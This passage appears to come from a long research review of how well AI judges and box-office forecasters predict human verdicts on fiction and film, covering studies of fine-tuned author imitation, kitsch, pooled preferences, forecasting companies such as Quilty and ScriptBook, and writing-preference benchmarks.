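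General readers also hardly agreed among themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. For writing quality with prompted AI, kappa was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers. A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers picked the same passage only about 55% of the time, as they would if readers typically split about 65 to 35. So even a judge that predicted the majority's choice for every pair would match an individual general reader only about two times in three. The accuracy of 73% to 78% on Reddit stories is consistent with this, because those judges predicted vote totals, and only for pairs with a clear winner.

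Because the writers agreed more with each other, their taste is easier to predict, but that doesn't make it correct. They had similar training and may have learned to dislike the same things.

### A gain without a judge

The lower half of the table shows the results after fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrow set of examples. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the text into passages of 250 to 650 words, leaving out the passages used in the test. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. Fine-tuning a model and generating text with it cost a median of $81 per author.

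After the models were fine-tuned, the writers chose the AI passage more often than the human one. They had chosen the prompted passages only about a quarter of the time. Part of the reason seems to be that fine-tuning removed some stylistic flaws. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The writers were also less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram rated as more obviously machine-made, and clichés explained about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it.

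During this training, nobody scored the models' drafts, and the procedure used no record of which passages readers preferred. The models improved by imitating good work, so the result supports neither the selection claim nor the training claim. It does show that a generator's writing can improve a great deal, as judged by readers, without such scores or preference records. Human judgment played a part earlier, when prize juries honored these authors and the researchers chose them for the models to imitate.

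The test suited imitation, since the instructions supplied the events of each passage and the models had to write only a page or so. It also used only one AI passage for each of the 30 authors. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may please expert readers without fine-tuning. In a larger blind quiz in *The New York Times*, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. Better models might shrink the gap between general readers and writers, but even after fine-tuning, general readers favored the AI by a wider margin than the writers did.

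### Enjoyment and kitsch

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, suggest why people might enjoy AI writing that they also find hollow. They use the philosopher Tomas Kulka's account of kitsch. According to Kulka, kitsch depicts a subject, such as children running on grass, that reliably triggers a stock emotion. Its style is competent and conventional, which makes the subject instantly recognizable, and it adds little to what people already associate with it.

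Klinge and colleagues argue that training language models to predict the next piece of text makes common continuations more likely, which favors conventional style and familiar emotions. RLHF then rewards whatever raters like, which favors mass appeal. Klinge and colleagues also argue that language models have no inner life and therefore no artistic intention, a claim that a survey of readers could not test.

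To test the rest, the researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise and then wrote a new story from that premise alone. The researchers asked 101 participants to choose one of four definitions of kitsch and to compare the human and AI versions. People who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content picked the AI story as the kitschier one in 85% of their votes. The figure was 71% for those who defined it as writing that is very easy to take in, but only 32% for those who defined it as bad art. Overall, participants enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of comparisons, and the preference was similar whichever definition they had chosen.

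A poetry study by Porter and Machery (2024) supports the same conclusion. According to Klinge and colleagues, readers liked poems by ChatGPT 3.5 more than poems by human poets, and were more likely to think the AI poems were written by a human. They preferred the AI poems because these were more straightforward and accessible. One of the AI poems, in the style of Lord Byron, describes a beautiful woman whose eyes shine like stars and whose heart is broken.

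There is good evidence that these stories are both enjoyable and kitschy, though it comes from ten pairs of stories and a single model. The evidence that training makes kitsch almost unavoidable is weaker, because the experiment didn't compare models before and after RLHF and so can't show which part of the training is responsible. Klinge and colleagues find it hard to imagine a training method that would solve the problem, but fine-tuning on one author's books removed much of what expert readers disliked in GPT-4o's prose. They could reply that a skilled imitation of Margaret Atwood is still kitsch because it borrows its force from her, and that a blind test of which passage is better written can't detect this fault.

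### Shared standards and personal taste

Some disagreements about quality come from taste, and others from one person missing a fault that another noticed. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what professionals agree on from what they don't. They collected about 15,000 judgments from 28 professional creatives on AI-made advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop applications. The professionals chose between pairs of outputs, explained their choices, and rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

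The professionals agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about whether it looked good. They also agreed about plain failures, such as illegible text. But one professional found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another found it cheap. Their comments suggested a rough order of priorities: they first rejected unusable outputs, then ranked the rest by how well they followed the prompt, and used appearance to decide between close candidates.

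Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), also changed over the course of a project. For advertising images it rose from 0.35 at the first ideas stage to 0.55 at the final corrections stage, when people increasingly judged things that can be checked, such as typography. For web pages it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the final stage every model produced acceptable pages, and the professionals justified their choices more by personal preference.

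Hopkins and colleagues conclude that models should reliably meet the shared standards and let users direct matters of taste. This is sensible advice, but their figures don't prove that all the remaining disagreement is taste. With only about five evaluators in each field, some of it could be due to haste or chance. Showing people the same pair again weeks later would test this directly, since a real difference in taste should persist.

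Ginsburgh describes how the French critic Roger de Piles scored 56 painters in 1708 on composition, drawing, color and expression, with up to 20 points for each. Rembrandt got 15, 6, 17 and 12, and Michelangelo got 8, 17, 4 and 8. De Piles didn't add up the marks, and which painter comes out ahead depends on the weight given to each aspect. If all four count equally, Rembrandt leads 50 to 37, but if drawing counts three times as much as the others, Michelangelo leads 71 to 62. Any judge that gives a single score has to weigh the different aspects of a work against each other. An AI judge trained on human ratings learns those weights from its raters, so they depend on whom its developers hired.

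### How pooled tastes produce a compromise

Opposite opinions can cancel out when votes are pooled, as they did in a pilot for the kitsch study. Participants used their own definitions of "kitsch", and 50.7% of their votes called the AI story the kitschier one. The figure was 68% among people who took the word to mean sentimental writing and 31% among people who took it to mean bad art.

Pooling can also produce a clear winner that is nobody's favorite. Suppose that a magazine's readers are one third horror fans, one third romance fans and one third comedy fans, and that they rank four stories like this:

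| Rank | Horror fans | Romance fans | Comedy fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horror | Romance | Comedy |
| 2 | Mystery | Mystery | Mystery |
| 3 | Romance | Comedy | Horror |
| 4 | Comedy | Horror | Romance |

Two thirds of readers prefer the mystery to the horror story, two thirds prefer it to the romance, and two thirds prefer it to the comedy. Each of the other three stories beats one of the remaining two by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so those three get equal scores. A judge trained on these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula scores the mystery 0.69 above the rest, because a difference of 0.69 corresponds to a two-thirds chance of winning. The judge's predictions about the mystery are exactly right, but its highest score goes to a story that no reader would have picked first.

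If the magazine can print only one story, the mystery is a reasonable choice because it is everyone's second favorite. But an AI system can write a different story for each reader, and using a pooled judge then means that no reader gets their favorite. Developers could instead train a judge that takes account of who is reading, but they would need records of what each person preferred, and public vote counts include only totals.

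Pooled verdicts are still useful for filtering out bad work. If the example included a fifth story whose characters change names at random and whose last page is missing, all three groups would rank it last, and the judge would learn to score it far below the others. In practice, critics and audiences agreed closely when they rated a year's worth of films, good and bad together, and the professionals in the Human Creativity Benchmark agreed about illegible text. A generator that often makes such mistakes could benefit a lot from a judge trained on pooled verdicts.

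A better generator produces fewer bad drafts for a judge to remove. Agreement about web pages fell once all the models could make a decent one, and Booker juries couldn't reliably pick the book that would last longest from a shortlist of good ones. When the drafts are all competent, a judge based on many people's pooled ratings increasingly favors the tastes that were most common among those people.

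## What box-office forecasts know about a film

Ticket sales are a doubtful measure of a film's quality, but they are public and exist for thousands of films. Researchers were training programs to predict them long before language models could write a script. If a program can predict which films will sell, a studio might hope to learn from it what kind of film to make. Whether it can depends on what information the program uses, which changes as a film takes shape. The script comes first, then the studio settles the cast and budget, and later it books cinemas and buys advertising. In the last weeks before release, the public starts to look the film up.

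### Forecasts from the story

In *From Storyline to Box Office* (2006), Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang tried to forecast a film's return from its story alone. They left out advertising and the number of screens because a studio deciding whether to make a film doesn't have that information yet. They could find electronic scripts for only 52 of their 281 films, so they used "spoilers", which are detailed plot summaries that viewers write after seeing a film.

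They drew three kinds of data from each summary. Microsoft Word's grammar checker supplied figures such as the number of sentences and the share of them in the passive voice. A program counted how often important words appeared. Three people trained in film studies answered 22 yes-or-no questions about the story, such as whether the hero has a clear motivation and whether the ending is a surprise. The forecasting model averaged the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, each of which sorts films by a series of yes-or-no tests.

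After training on 200 films, the model predicted whether each of the other 81 would earn more than the median return. That median was a loss of 27%, counting only the studio's share of American ticket sales. The model was right about 50 of the 81 films, or 61.7%. With so few films, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 51% to 72%.

Eliashberg and colleagues also had the model choose the 30 most promising films of the 81. Those 30 returned 5.1% on their combined budgets, while random sets of 30 lost 18.6% on average. This partly supports the selection claim, since the model was choosing among stories that other people had written. But a few big hits can determine the return of 30 films, so the result needs repeating on other sets of films.

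The model is much less useful to a writer. The measures that appeared most often in its trees were the share of passive sentences, words associated with violent scenes, and the number of sentences in the summary. The first and third describe a fan's prose, and a screenwriter can't sell more tickets by changing how a fan summarizes the film. Fans may also write longer summaries of films they enjoyed, in which case the forecast uses the audience's reaction even though it is supposed to be made before the audience sees the film. Eliashberg and colleagues considered whether viewers describe good and bad films differently, but thought the matter-of-fact style of the summaries made this less of a problem.

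Four years later, Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang had enough real scripts to try again. *Green-lighting Movie Scripts* (2010) used 200 shooting scripts and added each film's production budget. Budget alone accounted for 48% of the variation in takings, measured on a logarithmic scale, where the step from $10 million to $20 million counts the same as from $100 million to $200 million. On films held back from training, the forecast from budget alone was off by a factor of 2.03 on average. Adding everything extracted from the script, including the readers' answers and the amount of dialogue, reduced this to 1.98.

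The scripts helped only a little. The researchers' original method did worse on real scripts than a benchmark that assumes the same average return for every film, though they had expected real scripts to improve it.

They also applied the new model to two scripts that an independent company was planning to film. For the more expensive one, which would cost $50 million, the average forecast was $87.2 million, with a 90% chance that takings would fall between $2.8 million and $182.9 million. They used the forecasts to work out how to split $10 million between the two projects and recommended putting at least $5.5 million into the more expensive one, but the analysis did not include ways to improve either script.

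### Forecasts from the package

In 2006, Ramesh Sharda and Dursun Delen published the best-known model for forecasting box-office success from a film's general description. *Using Neural Networks to Forecast Box Office Success* (Henry, Sharda and Delen, 2007) describes and updates it. The model used seven inputs: the age rating, the number of rival films out that month, the stars, the genre, the level of special effects, whether the film was a sequel, and the number of screens on which it opened. The researchers left out budget because they regarded it as a trade secret. The model placed each film in one of nine classes, from flops that took under $1 million to blockbusters that took over $200 million.

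On 849 films from 1998 to 2002, the model picked the right class 36.9% of the time and came within one class 75.2% of the time. The classes were similar in size, so random guessing would be exactly right about 11% of the time and within one class about 31% of the time. Henry and colleagues later corrected the data, added more films, and tested a new version on 347 films from 2006, a year outside its training data. The new version picked the right class 49.9% of the time and came within one class 86.7% of the time.

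These are good results, but some of the inputs are suspect. The researchers rated stars and special effects themselves, partly from their own knowledge of films, and knowing how a film had done could easily have biased their ratings. The number of screens is a bigger problem. Distributors set it when the film is finished or nearly finished, and they book more screens for films they expect to do well. A model that uses the number of screens is therefore partly relying on the distributors' forecast, which they based on information that no script contains.

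### Forecasts from publicity

*Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success* (Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész, 2012) predicted the opening-weekend takings of 312 films released in the United States in 2010. Its model used the number of cinemas showing each film and how often people viewed and edited the film's Wikipedia page, but nothing about the film's content. About a month before release, the model reached an R² of 0.77. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, so it is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one.

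Page views alone predicted box-office takings about as well as the number of cinemas alone. The model did best on heavily promoted films such as *Iron Man 2* and *Toy Story 3*, and badly on small ones such as *Never Let Me Go*. For some of the least popular films, it predicted negative takings.

Comparing these studies can't show whether forecasts improve as release approaches, because they predicted different outcomes (return on budget, total takings, opening weekend) and measured accuracy differently. Mestyán and colleagues' study offers better evidence because the films and the outcome stay the same. The correlation between Wikipedia activity and takings rose gradually as the release date approached, then jumped around the day itself. Over that period more people heard of the films, but the scripts had long been finished.

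Some models also use information from after the release. *Analyzing the Impact of Release Season and Production Budget on Movie Revenue* (Jalili Torkamani, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of 0.652 for revenue and finds that budget and popularity matter most, while release season matters little. But its popularity scores and audience ratings come from an online film database that people use after films come out. The finding that popular films sell more tickets is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone who hasn't made the film yet.

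### Language models as forecasters

A language model can read a plot synopsis without a researcher having to turn it into numbers, so it might get more out of the story. Agah, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this at Comcast, an American cable and internet company, in *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs*. They wanted to find new films that the editors of Comcast's entertainment platform might overlook. They defined a "hit" as a film that later became popular on that platform, measured by how much users interacted with it. The paper doesn't deal with ticket sales.

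Agah and colleagues gave versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, lists of new films to rank. They compared the rankings with those of a simpler program that looked for films whose descriptions resembled recently popular ones. When given only a synopsis, the largest Llama model put the most popular film first 25% less often than the simpler program. When it was also given details such as genre and mood, it did so 17% less often. It did better than the simpler program, putting the most popular film first 28% more often, once the researchers added awards and information about who made the film, namely its cast and crew. The paper gives only these relative figures, so we can't tell how often the model was right.

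The newest test, *ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is a set of multiple-choice questions about films, games and music from researchers at Sony and two universities. The researchers tested models on films released in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models predicted each film's opening-weekend revenue by choosing one of four ranges, based on facts such as the genre, director, leading actors, production company and plot keywords. GPT-5.5 was right 77% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%.

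The same models did poorly when asked how a film's revenue would compare with its budget. Given four options, from a loss to more than ten times the budget, GPT-5.5 was right 31% of the time and Gemini 35%, against 25% for guessing. Yet both could pick the right budget range more than 90% of the time. The models can probably tell how large a film is from the famous names and big companies involved, and large films have large openings. It is much harder to tell from the same facts whether audiences will like a film enough to repay its cost.

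However, two small Qwen models that Kim and colleagues trained on the benchmark's older material got 63% and 67% of the revenue-to-budget questions right. These figures are rough because there were only 114 questions, but they are clearly better than chance.

The benchmark also shows why tests on old films are unreliable. Across all three kinds of entertainment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored 18 to 19 points higher on works from before December 2023 than on works from 2026. Their training data probably included reports of how the older works did, so a language model's correct "prediction" that *Titanic* would succeed may be memorized.

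### Why a forecast is not a recipe

A studio with an accurate forecasting model would naturally try changing the inputs to see how the forecast changes. Delen and Sharda recommended this in *Forecasting Financial Success of Hollywood Movies* (2012), writing that a company could use a trained model to find out "with a fairly high accuracy level" how much a particular actor, release date or extra special effects would be worth to a film.

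A box-office model learns which features accompany success in films as studios actually made and released them, so its forecasts don't show what would happen if someone changed one feature and left the rest alone. In the 2010 study by Eliashberg and colleagues, for instance, films with longer titles tended to do better. Sequels and adaptations of famous books often have long titles, as did *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, one of the films in the data, and they come with an existing audience. Adding five words to the title of an original drama wouldn't give it that audience.

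Suppose that 100 films come out in a year, half of them on many screens and half on few, and that half of each group have good scripts. The table shows how many become hits:

| | Good script | Weak script |
|---|---|---|
| Many screens | 24 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Few screens | 4 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

A forecaster who predicts a hit whenever a film is shown on many screens is correct for 90 of the 100 films, while one who predicts a hit whenever the script is good is correct for 56. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy would pick the forecaster who ignores the script.

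Suppose a writer brings in two drafts of the same film, one good and one weak. The screen forecaster gives them the same prediction, since the film will open on the same number of screens either way, so it can only guess which draft is better. The script forecaster picks the good draft every time, and in this example a good script raises the chance of a hit from 44% to 56%. The script forecaster is therefore more useful to the writer, even though it is wrong about 44 films in 100.

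Adding script quality to the screen forecaster's inputs wouldn't change any of its yes-or-no predictions, because in every box of the table the number of screens already determines which outcome is more likely. Better scripts do make hits more likely here, but a model that developers judge by its share of correct predictions would score just as well without that information.

Allowing only the script as input, as Eliashberg and colleagues did in 2006, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that car chases make no difference to audiences, but distributors like them and give many screens to 80% of films with a chase and only 20% of films without one. With many screens a film has a 90% chance of being a hit, and with few screens 10%, as above. Films with a chase then become hits 74% of the time, and films without one 26% of the time. A model trained on scripts alone will therefore predict nearly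 three times the chance of success for a film with a chase. But if the writer of a small drama adds a chase and the distributor still books few screens, the film's chance of being a hit stays at 10%.

The same forecast can help an investor and mislead a writer. An investor buying a share in finished scripts can use it as it stands, as long as distributors keep favoring car chases, because the investor is only choosing among scripts. A writer who adds a car chase is changing the script, which breaks the link between the chase and whatever used to come with it. A generator trained on this model's scores would be in the writer's position, and would learn to put a car chase in every script.

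Eliashberg and colleagues were more careful about this than most. In their 2006 paper, they said any attempt to quantify the "marginal contribution" of one story element was "doomed to failure" because the elements interact in complicated ways, but they still hoped their approach would give studios templates for successful scripts. Other researchers go further. *Predicting Movie Success with Multi-Task Learning* (2025) offers its model as guidance on scripts, casting and budgets, although the model uses the sentiment of reviews and how fast news of a film spreads, neither of which exists for a script that hasn't been filmed.

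To find out what a change to a script is worth, you have to make the change and hold everything else fixed. Advertisers can do this by showing different versions of an ad to randomly chosen groups of people, and some have used the results to train ad generators. But studios don't release the same film with two different scripts.

### Chance and imitation

Even a forecaster that knew everything about a film might not be able to predict its takings. The economists Arthur De Vany and W. David Walls argued in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (1999), a study of about 2,000 films, that film revenues have a "heavy tail". Extreme successes are rare, but far more common than they would be if revenues followed a bell curve. A standard formula for such a tail is

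share of films earning more than x = (m / x)^α

where m is the lowest revenue in the group and α sets how quickly the numbers fall away. If α is 1.5, doubling the revenue in question cuts the number of films that reach it by a factor of about 2.8, and the top 1% of films earn about 22% of all the money. Whenever α is below 2, the variance is infinite. In practice this means that the spread of revenues never settles down as more films come in, because sooner or later one arrives that dwarfs the rest. De Vany and Walls concluded that forecasts of a film's expected revenue are practically worthless.

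It is possible to forecast roughly how big a film will be. Budget alone accounted for about half the variation in takings on the logarithmic scale, and Sharda and Delen's model usually placed a film within one class of the correct one. But De Vany and Walls are right that dollar amounts are hard to predict, as the range of $2.8 million to $182.9 million for a single script shows. They are also right that a few films matter enormously. For part of their analysis, Jalili Torkamani and colleagues removed extreme cases such as *The Blair Witch Project*, a very cheap horror film that made a fortune. This is a reasonable way to steady the statistics, but a filmmaker with very little money would most like to know about that kind of film.

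Some of this unpredictability comes from people copying one another. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured the effect in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), usually known as the Music Lab experiment. On their website, 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they wanted. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others went into one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

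The same songs didn't win in every world, so success didn't depend only on the songs. The best songs, as measured by downloads in the independent group, rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could have almost any result. Watts later wrote in *The New York Times* that the song "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th in the independent group, first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world.

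The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged randomly on the screen and then in a list with the most downloaded at the top. The list made popularity much more noticeable, and in that version the gap between hits and flops was wider and the winners were even harder to predict.

These were free songs and mostly young listeners, so the numbers don't carry over to films. But the experiment produced eight separate outcomes for the same songs, whereas box-office data show only one outcome for each film. Even a judge that predicted exactly how much people would like each song on their own would have missed about half of each world's top five. So a judge can be poor at predicting hits and still be excellent at assessing quality. If developers trained a judge on data from only one world, as they must with films, it would learn to rate "Lockdown" as either very good or very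 bad, depending on the world.

Forecasts can also influence the result. In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed some visitors false download counts that reversed the songs' true ranking. Most songs then moved toward their false popularity, although the very best recovered in the long run. A studio could produce the same effect by giving more screens and advertising to the films its software predicts will do well, which would make the software seem better at forecasting than it is.

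### Companies that sell forecasts

Several companies have tried to turn forecasting into advice for studios. Malcolm Gladwell's 2006 *New Yorker* article *The Formula* described one of the earliest, the British company Epagogix. Its analysts scored scripts on many features, and a neural network turned the scores into a revenue forecast. In a trial on nine unreleased films, according to Gladwell, the forecasts were right about whether six would make or lose money and far off on the other three. Coin tosses would get at least six of nine right about one time in four. Epagogix also advised clients on which script changes would raise a film's revenue, but accurate forecasts, even for many more films, wouldn't have shown that this advice worked.

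Cinelytic, a Los Angeles company that signed a deal with Warner Bros. in 2020, sells software that lets a studio swap one actor for another and compare the forecasts. Delen and Sharda recommended the same experiment, and it has the same weakness here, because stars choose their films and studios spend more on promoting films with stars.

The Belgian company ScriptBook based its forecasts on scripts. In 2018 it said that its software, applied to 62 films that Sony had released, would have flagged 22 of the 32 that lost money. That figure means little unless we also know how many profitable films the software would have flagged, because rejecting 69% of all the scripts at random would also have caught about 22 of the money-losing films. ScriptBook later built a separate program, DeepStory, to generate scripts. The company could have tested the selection claim by generating many scripts with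 DeepStory and using its forecasting software to choose which to film, but it does not seem to have published such a test.

Quilty, which launched in 2026, gives a script an overall score based on its story, commercial potential, cultural relevance and ease of production. Its founder Daniel Wood told the magazine Film Threat that it sends different parts of the analysis to different language models, for example character analysis to Claude and financial modeling to DeepSeek. TheWrap, a Hollywood news site, tried it on four scripts whose fate was already known:

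| Script | Quilty score | Budget | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | 71 | $15 million | $2.3 million |
| *Barbie* | 70 | $130–145 million | $1.44 billion |
| *Sinners* | 69 | $100 million | $369 million |
| *Die Hard* | 63 | $28 million | over $140 million, mostly in 1988 |

Quilty gave its highest score to *Christy*, the only flop, but this is weak evidence against its accuracy. TheWrap says it had no strict method for picking the films and chose *Christy* because it had bombed. The top three scripts were within two points of each other and all received the same verdict, a "conditional green light". Quilty also scored the films as 2027 or 2028 releases, which put *Die Hard* at a disadvantage. It scored only the scripts, while takings also reflect the directing, the acting and, for *Barbie*, one of the world's best-known toys. Measuring Quilty's accuracy would take a few hundred scripts,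 chosen without regard to how the films did.

Quilty gave *Christy* 61 for commercial viability and *Barbie* 57. It described the script of *Sinners*, which won an Oscar, as the work of a "Tarantino wannabe". But it recommended budgets of $145 million for *Barbie* and $12 million for *Christy*, both close to what the films cost, though its $65 million for *Sinners* was too low. TheWrap found Quilty more useful on budgets and production than on creative matters. In the Sony benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were similarly good at estimating what a film had cost but poor at predicting whether it would make money.

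The founders make modest claims for the score. Simon Horsman, Wood's co-founder, presents Quilty as a source of information for people deciding which projects to pursue. In Film Threat's *Can AI Help Get More Indie Films Made?* (2026), Wood says, "We're not trying to be definitive", and leaves filmmakers to decide which of the 300 or so pages of feedback are valid. He gives the example of a script set in the 1500s, with jousting and scenes in seven countries, whose writer might want to know that it would be very expensive to film. That advice is useful, and giving it doesn't require predicting what audiences will enjoy. If writers use the creative notes to revise, however, they are assuming that a draft with a higher score is a better draft, which neither the score nor a record of correct forecasts can establish.

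Ganglani (2026) reports in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* that *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, the first fully AI-generated feature to reach Chinese cinemas, had taken about $180,000 by late October 2026 on a budget of $1.5 million. Its failure would count against the selection or training claim only if a learned judge had chosen its script or scenes, or helped train the models that made it. Ganglani mentions no such judge, and audiences may simply have been unwilling to pay to see an AI film.

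## How well AI judges predict human verdicts on writing

An AI judge of short stories can read everything that the human readers read, whereas a film's takings depend partly on advertising and the number of screens showing it. Researchers test such judges on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each question is usually a pair of texts, and the answer is the one people preferred. To build a benchmark, researchers find suitable texts, collect people's verdicts, and throw out pairs where something other than the writing probably decided the result. These choices matter because a judge that does well on one benchmark may do little better than guessing on another.

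### A test built from forum votes

The LitBench stories came with votes from r/WritingPrompts, but raw vote counts are a poor guide to which story readers liked more. Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the winner had to lead by at least a quarter of its own total. Longer stories still won 65% of the pairs, so the researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

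Cleaning the data this way helped more than adding data. A small judge trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times leveled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the rule but were not balanced for length, reached 70% and strongly favored the longer story in most pairs.

Among general models given only instructions, DeepSeek-R1 (71%) and GPT-4.1 (70%) came close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also given only instructions, scored 58%. After training on the forum's older stories, a Llama model of the same size became the best judge, at 78%. Training judges to explain their choices before making them lowered their accuracy to 72%. These are all old models, and newer ones may do better.

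Fein and colleagues also read 50 of the pairs. Winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while many losing stories were dry or confusing. Only some of the losing stories had bad grammar or were incoherent, so the judges had probably learned to do more than spot mistakes.

### A test with the plain faults removed

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to test taste alone. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres including fiction, poetry and advertising. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request. A program discarded about 15% of the answers for serious errors of grammar or fact, or for ignoring the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and good enough to publish). A pair went into the benchmark only if at least two of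 three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different.

On these pairs, 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9% accuracy and seven reward models averaged 58.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The pairs were only loosely matched for length, with the preferred English texts averaging 1,450 words and the others 840. A bias toward long texts would, if anything, have raised a judge's accuracy.

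The reward models' average also depends heavily on one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It is one of three that write out their reasoning before judging, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. The four that only output a score averaged 52.7%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning, but one exceptional model is weak evidence for this, especially since written reasoning made the judges worse on LitBench. Ying and colleagues also list identical English scores for two unrelated reward models in seven of the eight genres. This looks like a copying error, so the 58.2% average may be slightly off.

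On English scripts, 13 of the 14 LLM judges were right less than half the time, and three were right only 17% of the time. Guessing would rarely produce scores this consistently low. The judges seem to share a preference for the scripts that annotators liked less, although, based on the percentages, the benchmark probably contains only 23 pairs of scripts.

### Why the same judge gets such different scores

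OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are general models with no special training for either test. On LitBench, o4-mini scored 70% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 71%. On the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, they scored 57% and 49%, respectively.

Part of the explanation is that the Reddit stories differ more from each other. People with very different skills and ideas wrote them, so a judge has many clues. The texts in WritingPreferenceBench are all competent answers by language models to the same request. Removing the errors does make the task harder, but Ying and colleagues go too far when they infer that current judges have mainly learned to detect errors, given what Fein and colleagues saw in the losing Reddit stories.

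The two benchmarks also record the opinions of different people. A LitBench verdict pools the votes of at least 24 Reddit users, assuming nobody voted for both stories. The English verdicts in WritingPreferenceBench come from four annotators who had trained together for eight hours on a shared scoring guide. A judge could predict what is popular and still fail to predict what those four people prefer. The low scores therefore show only that the judges failed to predict this group's view of quality, not that they can't recognize quality at all.

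A trained judge's accuracy also depends on how closely the test resembles its training data. Fein and colleagues' best judge, which scored 78%, was trained on earlier stories from the same forum. On five other sets of writing comparisons, most of them involving AI text that someone had edited, it scored between 47% and 67%. It scored 54% on the set from LM Arena, a website where users vote between answers by two AI models.

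Other judges have the same weakness. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges, most of them variants of two open models, on both LitBench and the LM Arena set. All 20 scored higher on LitBench, by 2 to 11 points.

### A preference for AI prose

Judges may also favor writing by language models. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories. It gave the AI stories higher average scores on all 11 qualities. People's ratings showed a clear difference on only two, authenticity and elaboration, and the AI stories were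 ahead on both. The table gives average scores for three of the 11:

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Llama's scores favored the AI stories by much more than people's did for novelty, but by almost the same amount for overall creativity. Llama's creativity gap is statistically clear only because its scores hardly vary. That lack of variation is a worse problem for anyone choosing among AI drafts. Llama gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity, so its scores could not identify the best one.

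Llama 3.3 did vary its scores for the human stories, but they agreed little with people's scores. The rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated orderings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These figures probably understate the agreement, because each story had only about two human ratings. The comparison between human and AI stories is also problematic, because almost all the participants were native Italian speakers and Gemini had produced the Italian versions of the human stories, which may have made them read more like AI prose. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and the researchers tested no other judge.

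*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias with many more judges. Each judge had to pick which of four stories people preferred. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Several reward models did worse than guessing, including one trained on professional writers' edits, which scored 24%. Existing judges were much less accurate when the preferred story was by a person and the others were by AI than when all four were by AI. Some of this difference may arise because language models helped choose the "preferred" story in the all-AI cases before people checked it, which would make those cases easier for other language models.

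Results for the largest models are more encouraging. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers marked which phrases in short passages of fiction were original and which made no sense in context. The best commercial models found the original phrases far more often than chance. They had more trouble finding the phrases that made no sense, such as GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A model with this weakness could mistake a strange phrase for a good one when judging writing.

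### Predictable writing and scrambled stories

An AI judge's bias toward AI prose might arise because the training that makes a model write predictably also makes it prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other model. The researchers measured predictability by how much probability another language model gave to each successive piece of a story.

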